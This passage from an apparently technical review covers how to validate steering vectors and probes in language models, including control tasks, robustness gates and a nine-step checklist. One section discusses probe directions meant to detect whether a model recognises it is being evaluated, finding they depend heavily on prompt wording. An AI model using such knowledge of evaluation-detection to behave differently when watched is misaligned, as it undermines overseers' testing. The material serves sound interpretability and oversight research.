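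Their robustness gate also shows how a fixed rule can mislead. It divides the average probability of the target answer after a prompt change by the average before the change. Encoding the questions in Base64 lowered this probability from 0.77 to 0.51 in Llama 2 7B Chat, which failed with 66% retained, and from 0.58 to 0.48 in Gemma 7B, which passed with 83% retained. Both ended near 0.5, the level of guessing, and Gemma passed only because it started closer to that level. Dividing the gains over the unsteered model instead, as Yang and colleagues do, avoids this problem. The models may also have been unable to read Base64, in which case the test is weak evidence about the vector.

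Setting criteria beforehand protects against mistaking ambiguous results for success. Pres and colleagues recommend stating which properties the steered text must have for steering to count as successful. Sadeghi and Becker accepted a direction as better than the mean difference only if it steered at least 10% better on data not used to choose it, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

The thresholds they had set in advance also limited what they could conclude about moving directions between models. Nine of the 12 model pairs were inconclusive under those thresholds, even though the mean difference kept less of its steering effect than the probe kept of its detection performance in 11 of the 12.

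### Controls for probes

A similar problem arose earlier in research on probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether an accurate probe reflects the model's activations or has just learned the task. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

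| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes were equally accurate on the real task, but the network could memorise far more, so its accuracy was weaker evidence about the activations. Considering selectivity could also change the choice of layer. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second than on the first (31.4 against 26.0).

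Other researchers questioned the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that random tags make an unnatural task. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same tag in the control. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that was highly selective by other tests reached 74.5% on the control task, which would have made it the least selective probe. Belinkov's 2022 review of probing covered such criticisms and a more basic one, that a probe's accuracy shows that the activations contain information about a property but not that the model uses it.

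Control tasks can detect memorisation, but they miss surface cues. If the positive texts are longer, randomising the labels removes their link with length as well as with the intended property. A probe that uses only length would therefore do well on the real labels and badly on the random ones, and look selective. For a probe that scores 0.94, a more informative comparison is the word-count classifier in AxBench, which has an AUROC of 0.914.

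Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, adapted the control to mean-difference directions meant to show whether a model recognises an evaluation. The two kinds of prompt in the usual test data differ greatly in form, as in Devbunova's experiments, and directions built to contain no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores.

Noël also wrote six ways to announce an evaluation and six ways to suggest ordinary use, and built a direction from each of the 36 combinations, keeping the task text identical. Across four Qwen 2.5 models, the correlation between the detection score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, depending only on the wording. Four models is a small sample for a correlation, but each wording gave a similar trend on separate halves of the test items.

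Recomputing a direction on different tasks would not have revealed that it depends on the wording. Directions computed from the same wording on separate halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different wordings. Since steering vectors often come from the same kind of contrast, developers should compute them from several wordings too.

### From cheap checks to steering tests

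The table puts the checks in order of cost and separates what experiments support from what remains a judgement.

| Step | What to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write down the intended use, the smallest useful effect, and the limits for side effects and anti-steerable inputs | Judgement, since the right limits depend on the use |
| 2 | Lint the file and audit the wording for length, negation and other cues | Measured for probes and for an extreme topic imbalance in steering; judgement for smaller cues in steering |
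| 3 | Read a sample of pairs and correct wrong labels | Measured: steering mostly survived 10–20% corrupted pairs |
| 4 | Recompute the vector on random subsets, then on subsets split by wording or a suspected cue | Measured for random noise; judgement for how much disagreement between wordings is acceptable |
| 5 | Compute directional agreement or a separation metric on held-out pairs, and drop only the worst candidates | Measured for multiple choice; unproven for generated text |
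| 6 | Shortlist about three layers by separation and add a middle layer | Measured for the top three; judgement for the middle layer |
| 7 | Steer on validation prompts in the intended format to choose the layer and strength | Measured: Raj found that validation effects closely predicted effects on new questions from the same datasets |
| 8 | Compare the vector with the unsteered model, a written prompt, and random vectors with equal side effects | Measured for prompting, which often does better; judgement for the choice of random vectors |
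| 9 | Fix all settings, then test new prompts and formats, unrelated tasks and other safety behaviours, and count anti-steerable inputs | Measured: effects and side effects change between settings; judgement for which settings to include |

A failure in steps 2 to 4 usually means the data needs repair. Steps 5 and 6 are worth doing only if they save compute-heavy steering runs, so a developer who tests on multiple-choice questions can skip them and go straight to a layer sweep. A developer can stop before step 9 if a prompt meets the limits from step 1 and the vector offers no advantage over it, such as resistance to users who try to override the behaviour.

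For a probe, steps 1 to 4 are almost the same, except that limits on missed cases and false alarms replace the limits for steering. The developer then compares the probe with a word-count classifier, tests it on data from other sources, and measures how many cases it catches at a false-alarm rate acceptable for the application. Experiments support each of these tests, but the developer must again judge how many new sources are enough.
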